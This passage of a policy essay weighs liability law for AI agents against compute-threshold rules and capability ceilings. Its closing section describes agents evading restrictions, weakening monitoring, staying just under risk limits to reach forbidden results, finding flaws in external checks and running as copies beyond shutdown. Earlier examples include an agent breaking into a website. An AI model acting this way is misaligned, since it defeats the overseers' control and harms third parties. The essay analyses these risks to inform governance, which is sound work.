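Liability rules make someone pay after harm has occurred. They can also prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. An injured person might rely on negligence, product liability or agency law.

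In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A clinic that lets an agent cancel scans on its own, and tells it to fill every free slot, looks careless. It is harder to blame a deployer whose agent breaks into a website while looking up health statistics. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warns in *AB 316* (2025) that courts may struggle with such cases, because negligence depends partly on whether someone could have foreseen the harm.

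Product liability concerns defects, such as a dangerous design or an inadequate warning. Under strict product liability, the injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, which is useful against developers because customers cannot inspect their work. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes bills in Illinois, New York and other states that would apply product liability to AI. Companies would still argue about whether the defect was in the model, the scaffold or the customer's settings.

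Agency law makes an employer responsible for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. AI agents resemble employees in that deployers delegate tasks to them, but software is not a legal person, and whether an employee did wrong often depends on what the employee intended or should have known. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2024 article by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin whose title describes AI systems as "risky agents without intentions".

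In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case about wrong advice from a chatbot, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule has applied since 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. The statute's definition of AI has no compute or revenue threshold, so the rule covers a clinic's small scheduling model as well as a frontier model.

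The statute removes one defense but does not make anyone automatically liable. A defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that its conduct did not cause the harm, or that another company was more at fault. The law firm Baker Botts thinks the statute makes explicit what courts would probably have decided anyway. It contrasts the statute with Texas's AI law, which depends on intent and so poorly suits cases where an agent does something its operator did not expect.

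Some state proposals would make developers and deployers jointly liable, which would help victims who cannot tell whose part of an agent failed. Others would protect companies that follow recognised risk-management practices. This would give deployers a reason to limit permissions and keep records, but it could reward paperwork that does little to improve an agent's behaviour.

Liability works badly when the defendant cannot pay. Suppose a small firm has $1 million in assets, no insurance, and an agent with a 1% chance of causing $10 million in damage. The expected damage is $100,000, so a $50,000 safeguard that removed the risk would be worth buying. But the firm can lose only its $1 million, so its own expected loss is $10,000 and it would save money by leaving the safeguard out. Compulsory insurance could correct this if insurers could estimate the risk.

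### The case against relying on these rules alone

Compensation after the fact cannot remedy some harms. If an agent helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, no company could compensate all the victims, and the courts might not be able to function. Approval and path checks act earlier, but they depend on every deployer using them properly, and a few careless deployers could be enough to cause a disaster.

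Many deployers also lack the knowledge to set good limits. A clinic knows which appointments are urgent, but it cannot tell whether a model will look for flaws in other computer systems when its task becomes difficult. Testing for that takes specialised staff and access to the model. The clinic would have to rely on the developer's tests, but most of the agents in the 2025 index had no published safety results.

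Cost is another objection. If proper limits, logs and reviews cost each of 500,000 businesses $20,000 a year, the total would be $10 billion. If ten frontier developers each spent $50 million a year on safety duties, the total would be $500 million. This comparison overstates the case for rules on developers, because their spending would not stop a clinic from giving its agent reckless permissions. But it does support reserving the stricter duties on deployers for grave or irreversible actions, as Singapore's guidance does with human approval.

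A sufficiently capable agent may also get around the controls. In March 2026 Kaptein and colleagues called it a reasonable but fragile assumption that current agents did not plan their actions to avoid detection. OpenAI's later disclosures about agents that evaded restrictions and weakened monitoring make that assumption harder to rely on. An agent that could remember past tasks and see its own risk scores might learn to keep each step just below the limit while still reaching a forbidden result. Putting the checks outside the agent helps, but a model that is good at finding software flaws may find one in the checks.

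Rules based on a compute threshold can address some of these weaknesses before anyone deploys an agent. They can require a few well-funded developers to test whether a model escapes restrictions or deceives monitors, and to protect it from theft. A clinic that deploys the agent could not do either. These rules also give a regulator a short list of companies to inspect, whereas rules for deployers may apply to hundreds of thousands.

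A capability ceiling protects regardless of the deployer's skill or the agent's obedience. If governments can enforce the ceiling and nobody builds a model that can defeat a well-made permission system, the clinic's limits are much more likely to hold. The ceiling would have to take effect before such a model existed, because an off switch or a court judgment may not stop copies already running elsewhere.
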